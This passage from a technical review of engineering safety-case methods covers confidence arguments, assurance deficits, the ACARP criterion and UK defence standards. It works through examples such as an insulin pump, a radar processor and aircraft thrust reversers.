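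Under their method, a reviewer reads the confidence argument for an item and divides a total of 1 among belief that the item is sufficient, belief that it is insufficient, and an undecided remainder. Their example uses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. They want reviewers to score insufficiency separately to guard against confirmation bias, which they blame for much of what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. This is a useful corrective to the patterns, in which every claim is worded in the system's favour.

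Suppose that the verification and the testing both receive those scores. When both items address all ten requirements, Ayoub and colleagues combine them with Dempster's rule, a formula for merging beliefs from independent sources. It adds up the combinations that favour sufficiency and divides by the share in which the two items do not contradict each other:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55 / 0.8 ≈ 0.69

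When the items address different requirements, the method uses a weighted average, and the belief in sufficiency stays at 0.5. If they overlap on one requirement in ten, the belief rises to about 0.52. An author who mistook coverage for reinforcement would count each item as support for requirements it doesn't address, and would report 0.69 when the evidence justified only 0.5.

Double counting can also be less obvious. Replicability is one reason to trust a result, so an assessor who gives credit for both replicability and trustworthiness may be counting the same fact twice. Dempster's rule assumes independence, so shared deficits can also lead to double counting. In the insulin pump example, the tests used to justify accepting a possible error in the design document presumably also support claims in the safety argument.

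The confidence argument ought to justify its weights too, because a developer who can choose the weights can also choose a flattering result. In the example with no overlap, the weights are 3 and 7, which treats all ten requirements as equally important. If the belief in sufficiency is 0.9 for the verification and 0.5 for the testing, the average is 0.62. If the assessor then decides that requirement 1 matters as much as the other nine together, the average rises to 0.74, even though the evidence has not changed. That decision may be right, for instance if requirement 1 prevents a fatal dose.

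### A checklist for sources of doubt

These factors help an assessor grade evidence, but they are less useful to an author who has to think of what might be wrong with it. Ayoub and colleagues had proposed a tool for that purpose, the common characteristics map, a year earlier in *A Systematic Approach to Justifying Sufficient Confidence in Software Safety Arguments* (2012). As Guiochet and colleagues describe it, the map works as a checklist. The author identifies an item's type and looks up the kinds of uncertainty that usually come with that type. For the result of a process, these include the use of a language, tool or mechanism, and the artefacts involved.

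The pump's design document is the result of a process, so an author could apply the list to it. Under "language", the author would ask whether engineers might misread the notation in the drawings. Under "tool", the author would consider the word processor, and under "artefacts", the earlier specifications the designers worked from. Each specification also results from a process, so the same questions apply to it and to whatever it was based on. The author has to decide where to stop, and Guiochet and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may lead to complex confidence cases.

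A checklist like this is good at catching ordinary doubts that a busy author would forget. It is less likely to catch a doubt unrelated to how people produced the item. None of the four headings would lead an author to think of a patient who alters the pump after the designers have finished. The map also covers only context and solutions, not inferences, so an author could complete every entry for the steam tank without asking where the steam goes when the valve opens.

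## What an assurance deficit is and how to find one

The path of the steam from the relief valve is an assurance deficit because it affects whether the tank is safe and nobody yet knows where the steam goes. However, the early papers define the term in three ways, and the same item can be a deficit under one definition but not another.

Hawkins and colleagues define a deficit as a knowledge gap that prevents total confidence. The other two definitions come from Menon, Hawkins and colleagues' *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, which summarises a Standard of Best Practice that the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned. They first write that a deficit exists when a safety case does not provide sufficient assurance. By this definition, a deficit is the shortfall between the assurance a claim requires and the assurance it has achieved. Later they apply the term to any residual uncertainty,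 large or small, in demonstrating that software is safe.

These definitions give different answers for the radar data processor. A sound test of 5,000 clean hours provides the 95% confidence that the CAA requires, so there is no deficit if the term means a shortfall in assurance. But a processor exactly at the limit would pass such a test about one time in twenty, so a knowledge gap and some residual uncertainty remain. If a longer test showed the processor failing ten times as often as the limit allows, the engineers would know that the claim is false and would have no knowledge gap to fill. There would still be a total shortfall in assurance, but calling it a deficit would wrongly suggest that they need more evidence rather than a better processor.

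The shortfall definition also fits badly with the rest of the method. Menon and colleagues write that deficits are almost inevitable and that the question is whether they are justified. But under the shortfall definition, a claim with all the assurance it requires would have no deficit to justify. The patterns for confidence arguments need a broader definition too, because the writer of an argument lists the deficits before judging whether each is acceptable. The knowledge-gap and residual-uncertainty definitions cover nearly the same items in practice, but "knowledge gap" is more useful to an engineer because it identifies something that somebody could find out.

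### The missing loop analysis

Hawkins and colleagues give a software example of a deficit. A safety argument includes the claim that a piece of code will always return a value. If the code contains a loop that never ends, it may return nothing. Control-flow analysis, which traces the possible paths through a program without running it, can reveal such loops, but nobody in the example has done it.

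They call such a place a blind spot, and want the author to ask how likely the analysis is to find an infinite loop. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find one. Suppose engineers, from experience with similar code, put the chance of such a loop at 2%, and that only one input in 10,000 would trigger it. Code with the loop would still pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time, so passing them all would lower the engineers' estimate only from 2% to about 1.8%.

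If this code calculates doses in an insulin pump, several other things may look like the deficit without being it:

| Term | In the loop example | How it differs from the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump stops delivering insulin and the patient's blood sugar rises | It can harm the patient whatever the engineers know |
| Known fault | Engineers have found a loop that never ends | They already have the answer and need to repair the code |
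| Counter-evidence | A log shows that a pump froze during a calculation | It already exists, whereas a deficit is a place where it might turn up |
| Defeater | "The code may never return a value, because nobody has checked its loops" | It is any stated reason for doubt, including evidence that the claim is false |
| Departure from a standard | The standard requires control-flow analysis and the developer left it out | It concerns what the standard requires, not what anyone knows |

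The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants a case to report deficiencies in the system's known performance as well as deficiencies in the evidence. Engineers need to distinguish the two because they call for different work. For example, more analysis would not help with a loop that engineers have already found.

Compliance with a standard does not determine whether there is an assurance deficit. A developer may skip the required control-flow analysis but avoid a deficit by proving in another way that every loop ends. Another developer may fully follow a standard that never mentions loops and still not know whether an endless loop could freeze the pump.

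Deficits help engineers focus their search for counter-evidence, which could otherwise go on forever. Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's safety standard, requires people to keep trying to refute a safety case throughout the system's life, and a list of deficits gives them somewhere to start. Menon and colleagues add that counter-evidence from elsewhere can help engineers judge a deficit. For example, if engineers on a similar project found an infinite loop, the harm it caused there indicates how serious the deficit might be here.

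Assurance deficits are hardest to distinguish from defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting doubts about a safety case, counts evidence gaps as defeaters, so the missing analysis would qualify. The two differ in practice when nobody can settle the doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a procedure in which, if investigators can neither refute nor uphold a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim above that one remain unsupported. By contrast, an author may accept an assurance deficit, with reasons, and keep the claim.

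### Searching with guidewords

Authors lose information whenever they decide how to word a claim, which strategy to use or what evidence to cite. Menon and colleagues trace assurance deficits to these decisions, so they want authors to look for deficits while building the argument.

Suppose the author claims that the pump's software never commands too large a dose in any of its ten operating modes, but the argument covers only seven of them. Even if the evidence for those seven is flawless, there is a deficit in the inference, because nothing supports a conclusion about the other three. Covering seven of the ten modes doesn't justify 70% confidence either, because most of the danger may be in the missing three, for example if they are for priming, maintenance and recovery from a power failure. The author could reword the claim to cover only seven modes, but patients can still use the other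 three unless the designers disable them.

In 2009, Hawkins and Kelly published a method that can catch omissions like this. They borrowed it from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a technique from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team reviews a plant's design, using guidewords to think of deviations, such as a pipe that carries no flow, more flow than intended or the wrong substance. Hawkins and Kelly apply the guidewords "none", "more", "less", "as well as" and "other than" to the construction of an argument.

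They do so at each of the six steps in Kelly's method for building one. As Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises the steps, an author states a claim, defines the basis on which it is stated, chooses a strategy for supporting it, defines the basis of the strategy, and elaborates the strategy into smaller claims. The author repeats these five steps until evidence can support each claim directly, and the sixth step is to cite that evidence. After each step, the author tries the guidewords on the result. For the pump with ten modes, this might reveal the following:

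| Step | Guideword | Possible deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | More | The claim says "never", but the evidence could only show "very rarely" |
| 2. Define the basis of the claim | None | Nobody has defined "too large a dose", which differs between a child and an adult |
| 3. Choose a strategy | Other than | The author argues mode by mode, but the danger arises when the pump switches between modes |
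| 4. Define the basis of the strategy | As well as | The strategy also depends on an unstated assumption that patients don't change mode during a dose |
| 5. Elaborate the strategy | Less | The smaller claims cover seven of the ten modes |
| 6. Cite the evidence | Other than | The test report is for an earlier version of the software |

Applying the guideword "none" at step 6 would have revealed the missing loop analysis. An author can also apply the guidewords to inferences, which the common characteristics map leaves out. For example, an author who applied "as well as" to the steam tank's strategy might ask what else the relief valve does besides prevent a burst.

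Applying every guideword at every step is laborious. Five guidewords at five steps make 25 questions for a claim that the author breaks down further. A claim that evidence supports directly skips steps 3 to 5, which leaves 15. An argument with 60 claims of the first kind and 40 of the second would therefore need 2,100 questions. Most would take seconds to answer, but people who answer thousands of similar questions tend to stop thinking about them. As with ACPs, it is probably best to start with the claims that matter most for reducing risk.

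The guidewords are also generic. "Less" may lead an author to ask whether a list is too short, but only someone who knows pumps will think of the missing item. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers developers and reviewers a classification of defeaters to use as a checklist, which can supply some of the specifics the guidewords lack.

### Four responses

Once engineers have found a deficit, Hawkins and colleagues give them four ways to reduce it:

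- **Change the design.** Their example is a hardware backup, for use when nobody can practicably show that the software has the properties it needs. The pump could have a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts the software if it stops responding.
- **Change the operation.** The operator can limit the conditions of use. A hospital might allow the pump only where a nurse checks it every hour.
- **Change the safety argument.** The author can add an independent source of evidence, such as the service record of the same code in an older pump.
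- **Add evidence to the confidence argument.** Engineers can increase the coverage of their tests or, in this case, do the control-flow analysis.

The watchdog and the nurse make the patient's safety depend less on whether the code contains an infinite loop, but they don't show whether it does. The service record and the analysis provide evidence about that without changing the pump. The analysis is the obvious choice if it takes little effort, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. The analysis may therefore leave some loops undecided, and the watchdog would still be useful for those.

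A design change also adds new assertions to the argument. The watchdog is meant to prevent the pump from delivering too little insulin, but if it restarts the pump halfway through a dose and the software loses its record of how much it has delivered, the patient may receive much of the dose twice.

Engineers cannot close every deficit, and they may accept one if closing it would cost too much for the risk involved. When developers cannot justify a deficit and do not expect planned work to change that, Menon and colleagues want them to tell management promptly. Managers may then add safety work to the plan or have the developers repeat earlier steps. If neither is feasible, measures elsewhere in the system may justify the deficit and allow development to continue, provided the people responsible for the rest of the system agree. If nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit, managers must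 reconsider the circumstances in which the software will be used.

### A model deficit record

These decisions require a written record. Menon and colleagues ask for the deficit's local and system effects, the possible remedies, a comparison of the assurance each would add, and the names of the people who made the decision. *Defeater Cards* gives a further reason for keeping one, which is that developers can game an audit if nobody has documented how they identified, evaluated and resolved each doubt. A record for the missing loop analysis might look like this, with invented details:

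| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AD-07 |
| Assertion affected | The test results are sufficient evidence that the dose calculation always returns a value |
| Knowledge gap | Nobody has analysed the control flow, so an untested input might start an infinite loop |
| How found | Guideword "none" at step 6, during the second review of the software argument |
| Chance of counter-evidence | Low. Two of the three loops run a fixed number of times, but the third depends on sensor readings |
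| Local effect | The claim lacks support for untested sensor readings |
| System effect | The pump could stop delivering insulin, leading to high blood sugar |
| Existing protection | An alarm sounds after ten minutes without a calculation, but a sleeping patient may miss it |
| Options | Control-flow analysis: three days, and likely to settle the question. Watchdog: six weeks, and limits the effect only. More random tests: one week, and adds little |
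| Decision | Do the analysis before release, and reconsider the watchdog if the third loop remains undecided |
| Decided by | Project safety manager, on the advice of the independent safety adviser |
| Reopen if | Anyone changes the loop or the sensor, or a pump in use freezes |

The entry on the chance of counter-evidence gives a reason as well as a grade, so a reviewer who reads about the third loop can check the sensor instead of simply accepting or rejecting "low". The record also separates existing protection from protection the engineers might add, so that nobody assumes the pump already has a watchdog.

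### Challenging the argument as it grows

In his 2025 paper, Hawkins builds a search for doubts into the whole process of writing a safety case. He thinks existing notations are good enough and most problems come from how people work. They look for evidence that the system is safe, write the case after the design is finished, and treat it as paperwork.

His method has six stages. The author develops one level of the safety argument, looks for significant challenges to it, chooses a strategy for each one, and carries out the strategies before starting the next level. Independent reviewers examine the case at suitable points, and engineers monitor and update it for the rest of the system's life. A challenge can be a deficit, counter-evidence, or an argument that a claim is false.

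Hawkins gives an argument's author five options for addressing a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the safety argument, supply a confidence argument, supply an operational argument, or require monitoring. An operational argument gives reasons to believe that people will use and maintain the system as the safety argument assumes. The author uses an operational claim point, the counterpart of an ACP, to mark where it attaches. Some of its evidence, such as audit reports, won't exist until the system is in use, but the designers can specify in advance what the operators will have to show.

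He illustrates the method with an infusion pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers question whether the log is complete and find counter-evidence from earlier pumps, whose materials caused allergic reactions in some patients. They add that hazard to the log and a matching claim to the safety argument. They also supply a confidence argument about how the team identified hazards, and set up a scheme for users to report new ones.

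The main improvement over the earlier work is that developers challenge the first level of the argument before writing the second, when they may still be able to change the design cheaply. However, allowing them to rebut a challenge carries some risk. In the example, the developers reject the challenge that a user might modify the pump because tests before release showed it to be tamper-proof. Such tests can show only that the testers failed to modify it. The 2011 example kept this possibility as a deficit, which seems more cautious. Hawkins does at least want authors to record rebutted challenges, so a later reader could reopen this one. He has not yet reported how the method works for independent developers or on a more complex system.

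### Gaps that nobody has thought of

After the correction, the hazard log in Hawkins's example has four entries. It still omits electric shock, one of the pump's five hazards in the 2011 paper. The example is deliberately simple, so this is not a mistake in a real safety case, but it illustrates how little an author learns from being told that a hazard log may be incomplete. Anyone can say that about any log, and it doesn't help the author find what is missing.

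Hawkins and colleagues ask authors to identify deficits "as completely as practicable", which is a weaker demand than completeness. An author cannot list a gap that nobody has noticed and can give only indirect reasons to think that few remain, such as the competence of the people who searched.

Comparing separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many deficits remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 deficits, a colleague working alone finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The colleague has found half of the reviewer's 12. If the colleague also found about half of all the deficits, there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This assumes that the searches are independent and that all the deficits are equally easy to find. If both people trained at the same company and neither would ever think of electric shock, the estimate will be too low, and they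 won't be able to tell from their lists.

Hawkins's other safeguard is to monitor the system in use. Hazard reports can reveal a hazard that nobody predicted, and operators can then restrict the system or stop using it while engineers revise the case. But reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and rare hazards take a long time to appear. If an unlisted hazard harms one patient in every 10,000 years of pump use, a hospital group with 1,000 pumps in constant use would see one case every ten years on average, and somebody would still have to recognise that the pump had caused it.

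## When remaining uncertainty is acceptable: the ACARP criterion

Some of the deficits engineers find will cost more to close than the information gained is worth. British law already had a rule for a similar choice about risk, and safety engineers adapted it to decide when they may stop gathering evidence.

### From risk to confidence

The legal rule is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). It requires people to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. An employer must fit a £1,000 machine guard that would prevent an expected £10,000 of harm, but need not spend £1 million to prevent the same harm. Safehand's *ALARP in digital health* (2018) traces the principle to the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably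 practicable", which the Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) treats as essentially the same test.

Engineers often draw ALARP as a carrot, wide at the top where the risks are greatest. Risks at the top are intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce them. Risks at the tip are broadly acceptable and need no further work. In between, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) adds a window of uncertainty beside the risk on this diagram, much like a confidence interval. A risk that engineers place in the middle may really lie near the top.

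ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable", is a rule about how much effort to spend on reducing the remaining uncertainty. It came from the nuclear industry. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) credit it to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998), a report by a study group to which two of the three had contributed. The group wanted ACARP to accompany ALARP, so that a developer would have to justify both the failure rate it claimed and its confidence in that claim. By 2007 nobody had adopted the recommendation.

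Menon, Hawkins and McDermid adopted the idea in August 2009, in the Standard of Best Practice they wrote for the Ministry of Defence. In their version, a developer may leave an assurance deficit open if closing it would cost too much relative to the difference it would make.

### Impact and the three bands

Menon and colleagues measure that difference by the deficit's impact on the "claimed risk position", roughly the safety case's claims about which hazards exist, how large the risks are and how well the system controls them. The engineers assess this impact in two steps.

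Engineers first ask how much the safety argument depends on the truth of the claim that the deficit affects. For example, a voter compares the outputs of several redundant channels and passes on the majority result. A false claim about the voter could undo the benefit of all the channels, so it needs more assurance than a claim about a part that does less to reduce risk. The engineers then ask how much the deficit affects confidence in the claim, since some missing information would make little difference.

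The answers together put the deficit into one of three bands, which Menon and colleagues borrow from ALARP. The judgements in this table are illustrative and concern an insulin pump:

| Deficit | How much the claim matters | How much the deficit matters to the claim | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the maximum-dose limit after a power failure | Greatly, because the limit is the main protection against an overdose | Greatly, because no other evidence covers this situation | Intolerable |
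| The tests of the low-battery alarm covered only one make of battery | Moderately, because the screen also shows the charge | Moderately, because other makes may run down differently | Tolerable, if further tests would cost too much |
| The test record for the usage-statistics screen is missing | Very little, because no hazard depends on this screen | Greatly, because there is no other evidence | Broadly acceptable |

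The last row shows why the engineers need both steps. Whether the claim is true hardly affects anyone's safety, although its lack of evidence would alarm a reviewer who considered it alone. The same deficit would be much more serious if doctors used the pump's statistics to set the patient's dose. Menon and colleagues conclude that nobody can declare a type of deficit acceptable, or a type of argument sufficient, for every system.

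The developer must reduce an intolerable deficit, whatever the cost, before the safety case can succeed. A broadly acceptable deficit needs no more work. The developer weighs cost against impact only for deficits in the middle band, where Menon and colleagues expect the developer to spend more when the impact is greater. Their overview does not define the boundaries between the bands.

### An illustrative calculation

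The figures in this example are invented. Nobody has analysed how the software in a radar data processor behaves when it is overloaded, and the analysis would cost £40,000. If the software has an overload fault, the fault will cost £5 million in harm and disruption. The engineers judge the chance that it exists to be 2%, and expect the analysis to find it 80% of the time if it does. The expected benefit of the analysis is therefore:

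0.02 × 0.8 × £5,000,000 = £80,000

This is twice the cost, so the developer should do the analysis. But the result depends heavily on the 2%:

| Judged chance of a fault | Expected benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £80,000 | 0.5 |
| 1% | £40,000 | 1 |
| 0.5% | £20,000 | 2 |
| 0.1% | £4,000 | 10 |

At 0.5%, the analysis costs twice what it is expected to save. Whether the developer may skip it depends on the disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit a cost can be before it counts as excessive. With a factor of 1, the developer may skip the analysis, but with a factor of 3, the developer must spend up to £60,000 and so has to do it. ALARP's "grossly" implies a factor above 1. Menon and colleagues write only that the cost must be "out of proportion" to the impact, so two developers could follow their guidance and reach opposite conclusions.

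The calculation assumes that a fault is cheap to fix once found. If the repair cost £3 million, finding the fault would save only £2 million. The expected benefit at 2% would fall to £32,000, which is less than the analysis costs.

The developer can use the same method to decide when to stop. If the analysis finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 2% to about 0.4%. A second, independent analysis of the same quality and cost would then have an expected benefit of about £16,000. A developer with a disproportion factor of 2 could stop without it, but one with a factor of 3 would have to do it.

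Menon and colleagues accept that formal cost-benefit analysis is possible in theory, but expect a qualitative judgement to be more useful in many cases. That is sensible when the 2% is little better than a guess, but a rough calculation takes only a few minutes and shows which guess the decision depends on. Standish (2020) built a tool to help developers choose among many kinds of evidence and applied it to several defence projects. The tool, described in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, searches for efficient combinations of evidence and lets the user consider their cost and time.

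In their 2011 paper, Hawkins and colleagues kept the comparison of cost with risk but dropped the name ACARP and the three bands. The bands can change whether a deficit is accepted. Suppose the chance of an overload fault is 20%, and the only useful analysis costs £5 million and has an expected benefit of £800,000. The cost is more than six times the benefit, so a developer using a factor of 3 could accept a 20% chance of a serious fault. Under the 2009 scheme, an assessor could call this deficit intolerable and reject the cost argument altogether.

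### How far the analogy holds

It is not obvious that a rule for spending on safety measures should also work for spending on evidence. Fitting a guard makes a machine safer immediately, but an overload analysis does not change the radar processor.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that greater confidence lowers the average failure rate an assessor should expect. Suppose an assessor thinks a protection system most likely fails on 3 demands in 1,000, but is unsure. The true rate cannot be below zero but could be many times higher than 3 in 1,000, so uncertainty raises the average. In their model, an assessor who is only about 67% sure that the system fails on fewer than 10 demands in 1,000 should expect an average of 10 in 1,000. If the assessor is less uncertain, the average falls to 4 in 1,000, although the most likely rate is still 3. They conclude that ACARP (as confident as reasonably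 practicable) is part of ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

This reply is only partly convincing. The model keeps the most likely figure fixed while the doubt shrinks, which amounts to assuming that the new evidence will be favourable. Engineers can't know that before they collect it. In the £40,000 example, there is a 1.6% chance that the analysis finds a fault and a 98.4% chance that it finds nothing and leaves a 0.4% chance of one. The chance of a fault, averaged over both outcomes, is still 2%. It falls to 0.4% only if the engineers repair whatever they find.

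So the analogy holds as long as somebody will act on an unfavourable result. If the delivery date is fixed and the managers would release the processor anyway, the analysis has no expected safety benefit and the £80,000 is fictitious. Developers can repair the system, operators can restrict its use, or the author can make a weaker claim. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where doubts about the software's development led to a claim ten times weaker.

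#### Estimating what nobody knows

ACARP also requires engineers to estimate how important missing information is. They need the analysis because they don't know whether the processor has an overload fault, and without knowing that, they can't be sure whether the chance of one is 2% or 0.5%. Accident records help engineers estimate familiar risks, such as workers falling from ladders, but a deficit often concerns a new piece of software that has no such records.

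Hawkins and colleagues rely on experts to judge the chains of events that would make an assertion false, and how much that would damage the safety argument. Experts can disagree widely on such judgements. In an experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, 12 experts judged the failure rate of a safety function over four rounds, and could ask for information and discuss their views. Three of them gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100, but they gave enough weight to higher failure rates that their average estimate was one in 100.

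Menon and colleagues recommend consulting records of similar projects. These records can help in estimating the size of the impact but are less useful for estimating small probabilities. If engineers on 50 comparable projects had done the overload analysis perfectly and found no faults, a fault rate of nearly 6% would still be consistent with that record at the 95% level. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% would take about 600 such projects.

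A more cautious approach is to assume the worst about whatever remains unknown. Bloomfield and colleagues derive a limit for an assessor who has a doubt of x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y. At worst, the system fails with probability y if the assessor is right and on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand is then at most:

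(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and an assessor is 99% confident that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000. The limit is then about 1 in 100, ten times worse than required, because the 1% doubt accounts for almost all of it. To meet the requirement, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence or that others would believe them. The assessor must also supply x, and in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that expert judgement will inevitably keep an important role.

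Engineers may not need a precise estimate. With a disproportion factor of 3, the £40,000 analysis is required whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.33%, so two engineers who estimate it at 2% and 0.5% can still agree to do the analysis. Imprecision is a serious problem only when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. It then seems reasonable to use the more pessimistic estimate, since the developer is responsible for supplying the missing knowledge.

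In *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, Reinhardt (2013) concludes from a review of past projects that weaknesses in current approaches, particularly in evaluating the risk of shortfalls in evidence, contribute to delays and to customers having to retain risk.

#### Many small deficits

Suppose a safety case has 30 deficits like the one in the example, each with a 0.5% chance of hiding a separate £5 million fault. A developer with a disproportion factor of 1 could accept each one. The total expected loss is £750,000, and if the faults are independent, the chance that at least one exists is about 14%.

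Adding the deficits together does not change the comparison of costs, since 30 analyses would cost £1.2 million and save an expected £600,000, the same ratio as before. But the combined risk may fall in a different band. An assessor who would tolerate a 0.5% chance of a serious fault might well find 14% intolerable, but would not see that figure in 30 separate records. ALARP has the same weakness when engineers assess hazards one at a time.

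Judging deficits separately can also hide a cheap remedy. Suppose one £100,000 study would address ten of these deficits as well as separate analyses would. The benefit is £20,000 per deficit, so no single deficit justifies the study, but the total benefit of £200,000 does.

Hawkins and colleagues' overall confidence argument is the natural place to make both checks, but they do not propose a limit for the total, so the author and the assessor would have to agree on one. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) include residual risks among four perspectives for assessing confidence in a case, along with its logic, its probabilities and the challenges to it.

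#### The developer who pays also judges

A developer who must pay £40,000 for an analysis has an incentive to estimate the chance of a fault at 0.5% instead of 2%. The developer may also count only its own losses. If its contract makes it liable for £1 million of the £5 million, its own expected benefit at 2% is £16,000, so skipping the analysis looks prudent. The calculation has to include everyone's losses, including those of people outside the contract.

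Under the 2009 guidance, managers consider whether the safety argument is acceptable only after the developers have judged that every known deficit is justified, or that planned work will probably justify it. An independent safety adviser can judge whether the evidence is technically sufficient, but management may make the final decision. The adviser's review is most useful as a safeguard if it covers the estimates behind the decision as well as the conclusion.

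A customer can also make its own judgement. Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, set out what defence suppliers should provide, and Spriggs (2019), in *Sufficient Assurance?*, offers customers, regulators and independent reviewers a guide to deciding what is enough. The conflict of interest is no worse than under ALARP, where the company that would pay for a guard also estimates its benefit. But an inspector can notice a missing guard much more easily than a missing analysis.

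### Standing in law and guidance

*Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) describes ALARP as a legal requirement for all safety-related systems, but adds that people often misinterpret it. Some regulators also require it for licensing. According to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, anyone applying for a licence to launch spacecraft or run a spaceport must demonstrate ALARP in a safety case.

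ACARP appears to have no comparable standing. The study group only recommended it, and the 2009 document is guidance on complying with a defence standard that itself binds suppliers through their contracts. That guidance also did not settle how to handle software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that useful guidance under the defence standard had "proved elusive" despite several attempts, and that the ministry had decided to bring back a software standard it had declared obsolete in 2005. Developers who apply ALARP also have more help with the calculations. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013) refers readers to cost-benefit analysis principles from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

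According to *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, regulators ask for confidence under other names and often require a confidence argument alongside the argument about risk. But they lack an agreed measure of how much confidence is enough. In the University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour* calls the required level a subjective judgement, and *Assurance deficits* lists accepting the associated risk as one way to manage a deficit, provided that the risk to safety is not unacceptable.

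In law, ALARP may still lead to some of the same decisions. If an analysis is cheap, has a fair chance of finding a dangerous fault and would lead to a repair, it is a reasonably practicable way to reduce risk, and a developer who skips it may be failing to meet ALARP. This reasoning does not apply to an analysis that would only increase people's confidence.

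## How much evidence a given risk requires: Defence Standard 00-56 and integrity levels

Customers and regulators decide how much evidence is enough in two main ways. They can require evidence in proportion to the risk and leave the developer to argue that it is sufficient, or they can assign each function an integrity level, a grade that depends on risk, and list what developers must do at each level. The UK Ministry of Defence stopped mandating particular processes in its main safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, at the end of 2004, but has since partly reversed that change.

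### What Issue 4 required

The ministry published 00-56, on hazard analysis, and its companion 00-55, on buying safety-critical software, as interim standards in 1991. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, 00-55 in particular became a forum for the fears and hopes of British engineers who worked on such software. Hamilton writes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that Issue 3 of 00-56 required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence instead of following set processes. This change gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf products.

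Issue 4 of the standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2007), kept this goal-based approach. It required a safety case to contain a structured argument that its evidence was sufficient to show that the system was safe. This implies an argument about confidence as well as one about hazards, although contractors did not have to separate them.

The quantity and quality of the evidence had to match the system's potential risk, its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. "Potential risk" meant the risk the system would pose without any safeguards. So a steam tank with an excellent relief valve still needs a lot of evidence, because the tank is safe only if the claims about the valve are true.

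The evidence for a requirement that produces a safeguard had to match the amount of risk the safeguard removes. Suppose the valve cuts the expected rate of bursts from one in 100 years to one in 100,000, while a warning light halves the rate of a less serious accident. If the claim about the valve is false, the true risk of a burst is 1,000 times higher than the safety case states, whereas a false claim about the light means the risk is only twice as high as stated. The valve therefore needs better evidence, but the ministry gave no scale for working out how much better.

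Contractors also had to provide diverse evidence, so that an error in one item would not compromise the whole argument. They also had to agree with the ministry on a strategy for providing it. To choose diverse evidence well, engineers need to know what each kind can miss. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, set out typical limits:

- Tests may not trigger every possible output.
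- Analysis depends on the accuracy of a model and its assumptions.
- Reviews are subjective, and another reviewer may not reach the same result.
- Field experience may come from a different environment, and may not have exposed every relevant error.

Two rounds of testing from the same mistaken specification share the same limits, so they would add bulk but little diversity.

Defence Standard 00-56 recommended looking for counter-evidence, but a contractor could apparently comply without actively doing so before the system entered service. Menon and colleagues quote a passage from the standard saying that people "should" challenge the safety case throughout the system's life in an attempt to refute it, but the standard's mandatory clauses use "shall" or "must". The closest mandatory clause concerns data from the system in use. If such data might refute the safety case, the contractor had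 to find out the true situation and, if the data did refute it, make the system safe.

### The interim standard of 2009

Project teams had trouble applying these requirements to software. Menon and colleagues give the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. In August 2009, the York researchers proposed the ACARP criterion in an interim standard of best practice. To help project teams, they also set out in that standard what a software safety argument has to cover.

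Suppose software controls an aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. If they deployed in flight, the aircraft could crash. One software requirement is that the reversers deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever.

| Part of the argument | What the author has to show for the reversers |
|---|---|
| Validity | This is the right requirement for preventing deployment in flight |
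| Satisfaction | The software meets it |
| Traceability | Engineers can follow it up to the hazard and down to the code |
| Quality | The code has no basic errors such as division by zero, and the developers controlled its versions |

The last row mixes two kinds of claim. Division by zero could stop the software from working, so it belongs in a safety argument under the rule that Hawkins and colleagues proposed two years later. Version control is a reason to trust the test results and belongs in a confidence argument.

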